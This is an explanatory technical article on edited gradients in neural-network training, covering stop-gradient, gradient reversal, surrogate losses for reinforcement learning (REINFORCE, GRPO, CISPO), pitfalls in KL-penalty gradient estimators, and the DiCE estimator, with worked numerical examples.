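# Stop-gradient, gradient reversal and other edited gradients: training without a minimised loss

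## How gradients are edited, and how to tell whether a loss lies behind them

Programmers usually train a neural network by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The loss depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

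Software libraries such as PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow compute the gradient automatically from the code for the loss. They also let a programmer alter the gradient on its way back to the parameters without changing the loss value. Such edits are routine in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), in methods that learn image features without labels, and in networks with a rounding step. The program still reports a "loss", but in many of these cases the parameters do not follow its gradient, and in some they do not follow the gradient of any function.

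### Backward rules

A program that computes a loss combines many elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials. As PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains, the library records these operations in a graph as they run, then traces the graph from the output back to the inputs, applying the chain rule. This is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Each operation has a backward rule that takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the operation's output and returns the derivatives with respect to its inputs. *Improving the Expressiveness of Deep Learning Frameworks with Recursion* (2018) describes these rules as a catalogue of predefined gradient operations, which the framework looks up one by one during the backward pass. Many rules need values from the forward pass. Squaring, for instance, has to save its input x, because the derivative is 2x.

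Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is the product ab. At a = 2 and b = 3, the forward pass gives 6. The backward pass starts with 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to itself. At a multiplication, each factor receives the incoming number times the other factor, so a receives 3 and b receives 2. In general, the gradient is (b, a).

The library never compares a backward rule with the function it belongs to. This hardly matters for built-in operations, because the library's developers wrote those rules with care, but programmers can also write their own. JAX's guide to custom rules includes a function that returns sin x for positive inputs and cos x otherwise, with backward slopes set by hand to 2 and 3. JAX returns gradients of 2.0 at x = 1 and 3.0 at x = −1, where the true slopes are about 0.54 and 0.84.

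The libraries enforce the form of a custom rule, such as JAX's requirement that it return one derivative for each argument, but checking that the slope is correct is optional. PyTorch (2017) recommends the gradcheck utility, which changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes, and compares the result with the backward rule. One user ran it on a layer that deliberately flips the sign of the gradient and posted the resulting error as *Failure to pass gradient check but the operation is reportedly correct*. A reply explained that the check was expected to fail because the true slope was 1 and the user had set it to −1. The layer still works well for training networks.

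There are good reasons to allow handwritten gradient rules. The function log(1 + eˣ) has a slope very close to 1 at x = 100, but the standard rules multiply zero by infinity there and return "not a number". A handwritten rule returns 1.0, which is closer to the mathematical gradient. Other handwritten rules depart from the mathematical gradient on purpose. *Tangent* (2018), which presents a differentiation tool for Python, mentions clipping gradients that grow too large, cutting off the backward pass through long sequences, and training models that contain discontinuous functions.

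A custom gradient rule is attached to a piece of code, so two pieces of code that compute the same function can have different gradients. JAX's developers ran into this with an early version of their mechanism for custom rules. They gave the function 2x a custom derivative of 3. Differentiating the function and then applying the result to a batch of inputs gave 3s, but batching first gave 2s, because batching rewrote the function as a plain multiplication and lost the custom rule. The developers treated this as a fault and rebuilt the mechanism so that the rule would survive batching.

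### Stopping and reversing a gradient

The most common edit is stop-gradient, written here as sg. It returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and passes back a zero gradient, so differentiation treats the value as a constant, as JAX's reference page describes it. JAX and TensorFlow call it stop_gradient, and PyTorch's usual version is detach. If the loss in the example becomes a·sg(b), the program still prints 6 at a = 2 and b = 3. The multiplication still passes back 3 to a and 2 towards b, but sg replaces the 2 with 0, so the library returns the gradient (b, 0).

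No ordinary function can equal its input everywhere and have derivative 0, since its slope would have to be 1. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) therefore treats sg as a symbol in a calculus of program expressions, with its own rules for differentiation. This makes the order of evaluation and differentiation matter. For example, x − sg(x) always evaluates to 0, and replacing it by 0 before differentiating gives a derivative of 0, but differentiating first gives 1. *Storchastic* (van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije, 2021) introduced a separate symbol for "evaluate now" to keep the two orders apart, and its library always differentiates first.

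A gradient reversal layer, another custom backward rule, also leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass, but it multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used it to train image and text classifiers whose internal features do not reveal which dataset an input came from. They called the layer a "pseudo-function" and defined it by two incompatible equations, one giving the value x and the other the slope −1. With such a layer on b, the example still prints 6 and returns (3, −2), or (b, −a) in general.

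Stop-gradient alone is enough to build all of these edits. Let u and v be any two expressions. Then

v + sg(u − v)

has the value of u, because the two v's cancel, and the gradient of v, because the stopped bracket contributes nothing. *Flexible and Efficient Surrogate Gradient Modeling with Forward Gradient Injection* (2024) uses the term "gradient bypassing" for routing the gradient through a different operation from the forward one. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* has a small example with rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Take u to be the rounded input and v the input itself: at 3.2 the value is 3.0 and the gradient 1.0. (The code there groups the terms as (v − sg(v)) + sg(u), so that the first bracket is exactly zero in computer arithmetic.)

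The same trick works for any update rule F(θ). Multiplying each parameter θᵢ by sg(Fᵢ(θ)) and adding the products gives an expression whose gradient is F(θ). For the reversed example, this expression is a·sg(b) − b·sg(a), whose value is always zero and whose gradient is (b, −a). Adding sg(ab) changes the value back to ab and leaves the gradient the same. Because any update can be written this way, code that computes a "loss" and takes its gradient is not evidence that training minimises anything.

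### Two copies of the parameters

Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, give a definition that avoids the incompatible equations. They write the loss as an ordinary function O of two copies of the parameters. The first copy is used wherever a parameter occurs outside a stop-gradient, and the second wherever it occurs inside one. They differentiate with respect to the first copy only, and then set the two copies equal.

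For a·sg(b), the function is O = a₁b₂. Its derivatives with respect to a₁ and b₁ are b₂ and 0, so setting the copies equal gives (b, 0). For the reversed product, O = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ + a₂b₂, which has the value ab and the first-copy derivatives (b, −a) when the copies are equal. In the unedited product, both factors belong to the first copy, so O = a₁b₁ and the result is the full gradient. Shen and colleagues call what this procedure returns a semi-gradient, borrowing the term from reinforcement learning. The ordinary gradient of the printed value is the sum of the derivatives in both copies, while a semi-gradient omits those in the second copy.

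In a·sg(b), the stopped parameter b stays constant because nothing else updates it. When the same parameters occur both inside and outside the stop, as when a network regresses on targets it computed itself, the stopped copy is fixed during each step but changes from one step to the next.

### The symmetry test

The update field is the function that assigns to each parameter setting the expected direction of the next move. To keep the signs simple, we assume that training moves along the vector the library returns, which is ascent. Descent flips the sign of every component but doesn't affect the argument. A potential is a scalar function φ whose gradient is the update field. If one exists, training is ordinary gradient ascent on φ, regardless of the loss value the program prints.

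Suppose the field (F₁, F₂) on the plane of a and b has a potential with continuous second derivatives. Then F₁ = ∂φ/∂a and F₂ = ∂φ/∂b. Differentiate the first equation by b and the second by a. Both right-hand sides become the mixed second derivative of φ, and the order of differentiation makes no difference to it. Hence

∂F₁/∂b = ∂F₂/∂a.

With more parameters the same argument applies to every pair, so the whole matrix of partial derivatives of the field has to be symmetric. Applied to the example, the test gives this:

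| Edit | Printed value | Update field | ∂F₁/∂b | ∂F₂/∂a | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ab | (b, a) | 1 | 1 | ab |
| sg on b | ab | (b, 0) | 1 | 0 | none |
| gradient of b reversed | ab | (b, −a) | 1 | −1 | none |

For a smooth field defined at every parameter setting, passing the test also guarantees that the field is the gradient of some function. Integrating the field along the straight line from the origin to each point gives that function, called the potential. For (b, a), the integral is ab, whose gradient is (b, a). The fields (b, 0) and (b, −a) fail the test, and their integrals have the wrong gradients. The integral is ab/2 for (b, 0), with gradient (b/2, a/2), and zero everywhere for (b, −a).

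Under the two-copy definition, the field's matrix of partial derivatives is the sum of the second derivatives of O within the first copy and the cross-derivatives between the first copy and the second. The first term is always symmetric, so any asymmetry must come from the cross-derivatives, which describe how the active gradient changes when the stopped values change.

With a single parameter, any continuous field is the gradient of some loss, namely the field's integral. For example, θ·sg(θ) has the value θ², but its computed gradient is θ, which is the gradient of θ²/2. The update therefore has a real loss behind it, and the printed value is twice that loss. With two or more parameters, the field must also satisfy an equation for each pair of parameters. A million parameters make about 500 billion pairs, so an edited field that satisfies every equation usually does so for some structural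 reason.

The two failures in the table differ a good deal in severity. Under (b, −a) with very small steps, the parameters circle the origin (with steps of finite size, the circle widens into a spiral). Starting from a = 2 and b = 3, the printed product keeps swinging between 6.5 and −6.5. No scalar function can rise all the way round a closed path and return to its starting value, so these updates don't maximise anything. Shen and colleagues compare such fields to M. C. Escher's impossible staircases.

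Under (b, 0), by contrast, b stays fixed, a moves at speed b, and the product ab rises at the rate b². This is gradient ascent on ab with the learning rate of b set to zero. Even giving a twice the learning rate of b produces the field (2b, a), which fails the test because its cross-derivatives are 2 and 1, although ab is still the objective. The test shows only whether the update is exactly the gradient of some scalar function of the parameters as they stand. An update that fails it can still push some quantity steadily in one direction, or settle reliably at a sensible point. Shen and colleagues prove that the updates in four methods of training fast image generators are not the gradient of any smooth objective, and that training still converges to the right answer under idealised assumptions.

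People who train networks with edited gradients still speak of "the objective", usually without asking what the term means. It might be the number the program prints, but the example prints ab under three different kinds of training. It might also be another scalar that happens to fit the updates, a quantity that the designer had in mind and the updates only approximate, or a point where the updates come to rest. If no scalar is being minimised, what could "the objective" refer to?

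## Surrogate losses as estimates of a real objective's gradient

The most conservative view is that training has an ordinary objective, and that the "loss" in the code was never meant to be it. This view fits reinforcement learning well. Someone who trains a language model to solve mathematics problems wants to raise its expected reward, which is the average score of the answers it samples. That average is a function of the model's parameters and has a gradient. But a library can't compute this gradient by differentiating through the program, because the program samples an answer at random and passes it to a checker that returns 1 or 0. So the programmer derives the gradient by hand and then writes a surrogate loss, an expression chosen only because differentiating it gives the right gradient.

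### The score-function estimator

Let p(x; θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the outcome x, and let R(x) be the reward. The expected reward is J(θ) = Σ p(x; θ) R(x), summed over all outcomes. Only p depends on θ, so

∇J = Σ ∇p(x; θ) R(x).

A language model has far too many possible answers to sum over, and samples can't estimate this sum yet because its terms are not weighted by p. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the weight. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p by p ∇log p:

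∇J = Σ p(x; θ) R(x) ∇log p(x; θ) = E[R(x) ∇log p(x; θ)].

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, estimates the gradient of the expected reward from the model's own samples. The program draws an answer, scores it, multiplies the score by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and averages over many draws. It never differentiates the reward R, so R can come from a step function, a unit test or a human judge.

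Suppose a model has two outcomes, A and B, and one parameter θ, the logit, which sets the probability of A to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for A and −p for B. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p = 0.5. The estimator multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability, so at p = 0.5 it gives 0.5 when the program draws A and 0 when it draws B, which averages to 0.25.

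Single estimates scatter around that average, and subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the reward can reduce the scatter. This doesn't change the average, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the mean of ∇log p is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, drawing A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and drawing B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The scatter disappears in this example, but some remains in larger problems. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the reward minus its baseline the advantage.

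### From the estimator to a surrogate

The gradient of sg(R(x)) · log p(x; θ), averaged over the samples, is the score-function estimator. In the two-copy description, the first copy of the parameters appears in the log-probability and the second in the distribution that produced the samples. The expected update is ∇J, so the update field has a potential, the expected reward J, which the program need not print.

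Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, turned this trick into a general recipe. Their graphs mix ordinary operations with random draws, and some of the nodes are costs. A parameter can influence a cost through a chain of differentiable operations, or by changing the probability of a draw on which the cost depends. The surrogate has a term for each kind of influence:

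L = Σ log p(w) · Q(w) + Σ c.

The first sum runs over the random draws w, and the second runs over the costs c. Q(w) is the total of the sampled costs that w influences, held constant, so it excludes, for example, costs incurred before the draw. Schulman and colleagues proved that the gradient of L is, on average, the gradient of the expected total cost. A cost that depends on θ both directly and through a draw needs both terms, and leaving one out gives a wrong gradient without any error message.

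The method works even when the function from a sample to its cost is discontinuous or unknown, as with a black-box simulator. However, the gradient estimates are noisy, and the noise often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. The method's guarantee also covers only the first derivative. A later construction, DiCE, extends it to higher derivatives.

Schulman and colleagues also give a version that replaces log p with the sample's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability at the time of sampling. When the batch is fresh, this ratio equals 1 and its gradient equals ∇log p, so the update is the same. Most language-model training uses some form of this ratio.

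### Why the printed value is no guide

For the earlier model, which earns 1 for A and 0 for B, the log-probability surrogate averages p log p. Each ascent step along the surrogate's gradient raises p and therefore the expected reward. Yet the printed value falls from −0.23 to −0.37 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.37, then climbs to −0.09 as p reaches 0.9. Someone watching only this number would conclude that training first failed and then recovered.

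The value of the ratio form doesn't measure how well the model performs either. Suppose p = 0.5 and a batch holds two samples, A with advantage +1 and B with advantage −1. Both ratios are 1, so the surrogate is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, but its gradient in the logit is (1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5))/2 = 0.5. Many programs subtract the average reward of each batch, which makes the surrogate start at zero on every new batch, however good or bad the model is. If the program takes several steps on one batch, the surrogate then estimates the improvement since the batch was drawn. For instance, if p reaches 0.6, the ratios become 1.2 and 0.8 and the surrogate rises to 0.2.

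Practitioners therefore have to watch other quantities. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team judge a run by its training reward and benchmark scores. They also track the model's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, and the gap between the probabilities that the text-generating software and the training software assign to the same text. An abrupt change in either can indicate a problem inside the model.

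### GRPO and CISPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is among the most widely used surrogates for training language models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The program scores them and gives every token, or word piece, of an answer the same advantage. In the version that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, the technical report on an openly released Chinese model, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average. Each token then contributes

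min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

to an expression that training maximises, where A is the advantage and r is the token's probability ratio. The program averages these terms over each answer's tokens and over the group, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Clipping matters because generating answers is slow, so programs take several gradient steps on each batch and r moves away from 1. With ε = 0.2, a token with advantage +1 and r = 1.3 contributes min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2, which is a constant, so its gradient is zero. A token with a negative advantage has zero gradient once r falls below 0.8.

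The original form of GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the objective. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the model solves a question with probability p, and the group is large. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), and the expected update, ignoring GRPO's averaging over answer length, is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so the update still follows a real objective, but that objective isn't the pass rate and doesn't appear in the code. A question that the model solves 1% of the time gets about five times as much weight, per unit of success probability, as one that it solves half the time.

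CISPO, short for Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, uses an explicit stop-gradient. Its developers at the Chinese company MiniMax explain the motive in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. They were rare in the base model's output, so their ratios tended to shoot up after one update, and clipping then silenced them for the remaining updates on a batch that the program reused 16 times. CISPO clips the weight and keeps the token:

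sg(clip(r)) · A · log π,

where π is the token's current probability. If the upper limit is 1.2, a token with r = 1.3 now pulls with weight 1.2 instead of zero.

Without the stop-gradient on the weight r, an unclipped term r·A·log π would have the gradient r·A·(1 + log π)·∇log π. The factor 1 + log π is negative whenever π is below 1/e (about 37%), so training would make rare tokens in good answers rarer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) keeps the stopped weight for the company's next models.

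Clipping the weight makes the gradient slightly biased, as *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as accepting some bias to reduce variance. In MiniMax's test on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched the performance of DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser upper clip, in half the training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best eventual performance among recent algorithms.

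Zheng and colleagues make the best case for still calling all this an estimate of the gradient of expected reward. The reward belongs to a whole answer, whose exact probability ratio is the product of its token ratios. If each token ratio is 1 + δ, where δ is tiny, the product is close to 1 plus the sum of the δ's, and the gradient of that sum is the token-level update. The approximation is accurate only when the δ's are very small. In an answer of 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.0001, the exact gradient gives each token a weight of 1.105, while the token-level surrogate gives it 1.0001. At a ratio of 1.001, the weights are 2.72 and 1.001.

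The ratios drift because the training program reuses old batches and because the program that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the one that trains the model. In *MiniMax-M1*, this mismatch alone stopped the reward from growing until the developers raised the numerical precision of the output layer. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because the two programs can choose different subnetworks for the same token.

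Zheng and colleagues tested this account on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With fresh samples, the plain score-function update with a correction for the software mismatch was the most stable. With reused batches, stable training needed both clipping and a method that replays the original choice of subnetworks. Measures that bring the surrogate's gradient closer to the true one thus also steadied training, which is consistent with expected reward being the real objective. The replay result is harder to interpret, because replaying the choices also changes the model that the update improves.

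### A penalty that loses part of its gradient

The drift penalty in GRPO shows how this device can go wrong. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[log(π(x)/π_ref(x))], with x drawn from π.

Programs estimate the KL divergence between π and π_ref from samples x drawn from π. The common estimators are k1 = log ρ, k2 = ½(log ρ)² and k3 = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ, where ρ = π(x)/π_ref(x). Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL divergence. Many programmers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually less noisy, and GRPO popularised adding k3 to the loss and differentiating it.

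Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating a correct estimate of the penalty usually gives an incorrect gradient. The two-outcome model is enough to see why. Let π give A and B probability 0.5 each, and let the reference give them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.223 and its true gradient in the logit is −0.347, so descent raises the probability of A. Differentiating the estimators gives this:

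| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Mean value | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | −0.235 | −0.458 | −0.347 |
| k3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.300 |

The estimators with the correct value have the wrong gradient, and k2, with the wrong value, has the right one. The divergence depends on θ through the number being averaged and also through the probabilities of the samples. For any estimator k,

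∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

Automatic differentiation returns only E[∇k], because the program treats the samples as constants. The recipe of Schulman and colleagues guards against the same omission. For k3 in the example, the returned part is −0.300 and the missing part is −0.047, so the full gradient is −0.347. For k1, the missing part is the entire gradient, so a penalty built on k1 only adds noise.

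k2 works because its gradient, log ρ · ∇log π, is the same as that of sg(log ρ) · log π, the score-function surrogate with the log-ratio in place of the reward.

The mean gradient of k3 is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), which swaps the two models. Tang and Munos argue that even this match is an accident. The expression log ρ + λ(1/ρ − 1) is a correct estimate of KL(π, π_ref) for every λ, and λ = 1 gives k3, but its mean gradient is λ times that of the swapped divergence. Setting λ = 2 therefore doubles the mean gradient and λ = 0 removes it, while the average value of the penalty stays the same.

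Both divergences are smallest when the models agree, but their optima differ once a reward is added. Suppose B earns 1, A earns 0, and the penalty has weight 0.1. The intended optimum weights the reference probabilities by e^(R/0.1), which leaves A with a probability of 0.02%. The optimum under the swapped divergence gives A a probability of 7.8%.

### How much the error matters

Tang and Munos first ran tests with 100 possible outcomes, where they could compute the exact gradient. When they minimised the divergence alone, differentiating k1 let the divergence grow, differentiating k3 reduced it slowly, and the correct estimator followed the exact gradient. When they added a reward, training with k3 settled at the optimum for the swapped divergence, and larger samples brought it closer to that wrong optimum.

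Their language-model results depended on how far the model was from its reference. When they trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on mathematics questions, starting from the reference, k3 and the correct estimator gave about the same reward for the same amount of drift. The two divergences nearly coincide when the models are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task in which the two models start far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 made little progress.

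Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two places to put the penalty. "In the loss" means that the program differentiates the estimator. "In the reward" means that the program stops the estimator's gradient and subtracts its value from the reward, so that the score-function surrogate handles it. The second choice supplies E[k ∇log π], which for k1 is the whole correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1:

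| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | wrong | stable |

The two-outcome model suggests why k3 in the reward does so badly. With π at 0.5 and the reference at 0.8, k3 gives a gradient of −0.047, which has the right sign but is too small. If π gives A only 0.1, the gradient is about +0.38, when it should be −0.32. The penalty then pushes the model further from the reference, so the drift reinforces itself.

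Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward produced the better models. At a penalty weight of 0.05, its relative gains over k3 in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and drift in both settings but could not explain the gap with those measurements. Lower penalty weights also gave better results, and in a separate test on predicting the behaviour of code, using no penalty worked best. Training with a correct gradient follows the stated objective more closely, but here the penalty in that objective lowered the score.

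In November 2026, *What Broke & Why*, a guide to failures in this kind of training, still reported that nearly every GRPO implementation differentiates k3, and it advised moving the penalty into the reward. That advice needs care with GRPO. When Yao and colleagues tried it on three Qwen3 models, all three runs collapsed. Shah and colleagues had used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The division matters when every answer in a group is correct, because their rewards then differ only by the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight, so even a tiny penalty produces advantages as large as those from right and wrong answers.

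### Repairs

The cleanest repair uses gradient bypassing to join the value of k3 to the gradient of k2:

k2 + sg(k3 − k2).

In the example, its mean value is 0.223 and its mean gradient is −0.347, both correct. The training library verl offers this combination under the name "k3+".

Another repair restores the missing part directly. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, multiply k3 by π/sg(π), a factor that always equals 1 but has gradient ∇log π. By the product rule, the gradient becomes ∇k3 + k3 ∇log π, or −0.300 − 0.047 = −0.347. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, without stopping the gradient through the numerator, which also corrects for reused batches. The paper makes this change because the gradient of plain k3 gives an enormous weight to any token that the model makes far less likely than the reference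 does, and it reports that these noisy updates degraded the model's output.

Many programs limit the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3 to prevent numerical overflow, but this can make a correct formula fail. The gradient is zero outside the range, so the penalty stops correcting the tokens that have drifted furthest, even though its printed value still includes them. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) found that a small group of such tokens typically drifted away before training collapsed. Its remedy is to continue k3 as a straight line beyond the limits, which keeps the gradient finite and nonzero.

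### Whole answers and single tokens

These repairs correct the penalty at one token, but an early token also affects which contexts the model reaches later, and therefore the later penalties. The exact gradient weights each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. Token-level losses keep only the token's own log-ratio and treat the distribution of contexts as fixed, so their update is a semi-gradient.

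Restoring the later terms has helped in some experiments and hurt in another. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including them reduced the divergence faster. Yao and colleagues compute the GRPO advantage and then subtract the later log-ratios. Compared with the usual penalty in the loss, this raised a 30-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a 2024 AIME competition problem within 16 attempts from 51% to 64%, but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's chance from 47% to 41%.

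Zhang and Ba recommend leaving out the later terms for long chains of reasoning. On seven question-answering tests with a search engine, a method with a whole-answer penalty averaged 10.6%, ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%, and their token-level method, which measures drift from a moving average of the model, averaged 34.8%. The methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap. Zhang and Ba also found that the swapped divergence, which k3 enforces by accident, often worked better than the intended one when both were computed more precisely (42.3% against 36.4%). Adding a term that keeps the model's choices varied closed that gap.

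Under the estimation view, noise can explain some of this. A sum over thousands of later tokens varies widely from sample to sample, so a biased but less noisy estimate may improve the same objective faster. Noise doesn't explain why the swapped divergence did better, because in that case the designers had written down one objective and preferred the model produced by a different one.

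## DiCE, a surrogate that can be differentiated repeatedly

A surrogate loss is only guaranteed to give the first derivative of the expected reward. Some kinds of training also need the second derivative, because they differentiate through a learning step, which already contains a gradient.

One such method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which looks for starting parameters θ from which a model can learn a new task quickly. A learning step on the new task leads to θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size, and MAML maximises the reward after that step, J(θ′). By the chain rule, the gradient is

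(I + α∇²J(θ)) ∇J(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²J, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) trains an agent whose opponent is also learning. The opponent's next update follows the gradient of its own reward, which depends on the first agent's behaviour. A LOLA agent maximises its own reward after that update, so its gradient contains second derivatives of the opponent's reward. Ordinary learners treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so their gradients leave these terms out.

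### Where the ordinary surrogate fails

Differentiating the surrogate twice gives the wrong second derivative, because the second differentiation ignores the effect of θ on which outcomes the program draws. In the two-outcome model, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, the expected reward is p and its second derivative in the logit is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), or 0.096 at p = 0.2. Differentiating sg(R)·log p twice gives −0.032 on average, which has the wrong sign. The missing term is the mean of R(∇log p)², which is 0.128. The original MAML code for reinforcement learning contained this mistake.

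Schulman and colleagues had suggested treating the gradient estimate as a new cost and applying their recipe to it again. That restores the missing term here, but Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, showed that it fails when the cost itself depends on the parameters. In their example, x is 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, and the cost is

f = x(1 − t) + (1 − x)(1 + t).

The expected cost is t(1 − t) + (1 − t)(1 + t) = 1 + t − 2t². Its first derivative is 1 − 4t and its second is −4.

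The first surrogate is sg(f)·log p + f, and its gradient is g = sg(f)·∇log p + ∇f. The mean of g is 1 − 4t, as it should be. Applying the recipe again gives g·∇log p + ∇g, where

∇g = sg(f)·∇²log p + ∇²f.

Without the stop-gradient, the product rule would also have produced ∇f·∇log p. At t = 0.5 the numbers are:

| Quantity | x = 1 | x = 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| First derivative | 0 | −2 | −1 |
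| Second derivative, recipe applied twice | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Deleted term, ∇f·∇log p | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Second derivative with the term restored | −4 | −4 | −4 |

This error can stop Newton's method from converging. The method looks for a point where the slope is zero by repeatedly subtracting the slope divided by the second derivative from t. Starting at t = 0.5, it reaches the answer, t = 0.25, in one step if it uses the correct second derivative, −4. With −2, it jumps to t = 0, then back to 0.5, and repeats this forever.

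Costs often depend on the parameters. Foerster and colleagues mention bonuses for keeping a model's choices varied, and the KL penalty in GRPO is another example. Even with a fixed reward, the recipe fails from the third derivative onward, because the first gradient estimate always depends on θ.

### The MagicBox operator

DiCE, the Infinitely Differentiable Monte Carlo Estimator, needs only one expression for all orders. Let s be the sum of the log-probabilities of the random draws that influence a cost c. The MagicBox operator is

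M = exp(s − sg(s)).

M evaluates to exp(0) = 1. Because sg(s) passes back no gradient, the derivative of M is M·∇s, so M reappears each time it is differentiated. The DiCE objective is the sum of the costs, each multiplied by its own M. Its value is the sampled total cost, so it is useful to monitor during training, unlike the value of a log-probability surrogate.

The proof that every derivative is correct goes by induction. Write c₀ for the cost and define

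cₙ₊₁ = ∇cₙ + cₙ∇s.

This is the score-function estimator for a quantity that may itself depend on θ, so the mean of cₙ₊₁ is the derivative of the mean of cₙ. It follows that cₙ estimates the nth derivative of the expected cost. The product rule then gives

∇(M·cₙ) = M·∇cₙ + M·cₙ∇s = M·cₙ₊₁.

Differentiating M·c₀ a total of n times therefore gives M·cₙ, which evaluates to cₙ. The same M works at every step because cₙ₊₁ depends on the same random draws as cₙ.

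The two-copy description shows why the stop-gradient does no harm here. M equals p/sg(p), where p is the joint probability of the draws. (Zhang and Ba's factor π/sg(π) is the same operator applied to one token.) Let θ₁ be the active copy of the parameters and θ₂ the stopped copy, which also produced the samples. The average of the DiCE objective is

Σ p(x; θ₂) · [p(x; θ₁)/p(x; θ₂)] · c(x; θ₁) = Σ p(x; θ₁) c(x; θ₁).

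In DiCE, the stopped copy θ₂ cancels, leaving the expected cost as an ordinary function of θ₁, so all its derivatives are correct. The cross-derivatives between the copies are zero, and the update field passes the symmetry test. In the log-probability surrogate, Σ p(x; θ₂) R(x) log p(x; θ₁), the stopped copy does not cancel, and the function has the same slope as the expected reward where the copies are equal but a different curvature. Editing a gradient therefore doesn't by itself destroy the objective, since DiCE uses a stop-gradient and keeps the value and every derivative of a real objective.

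To reduce noise, Foerster and colleagues add a baseline term for each random draw w:

(1 − M(w))·b.

Here M(w) contains only the log-probability of w, and b can be any quantity that w doesn't influence, such as the average cost. The term evaluates to zero and its gradient is −b∇log p(w), so it subtracts the baseline without changing the objective's value or the mean of any derivative.

### Tests on the prisoner's dilemma

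In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Independent learners often end up defecting against each other.

The expected return in this game has an exact formula, so Foerster and colleagues could compare DiCE's estimates with the true derivatives. With 100,000 samples, the correlation was 0.999 for the gradients and 0.97 for the Hessians. The baseline made a large difference to accuracy.

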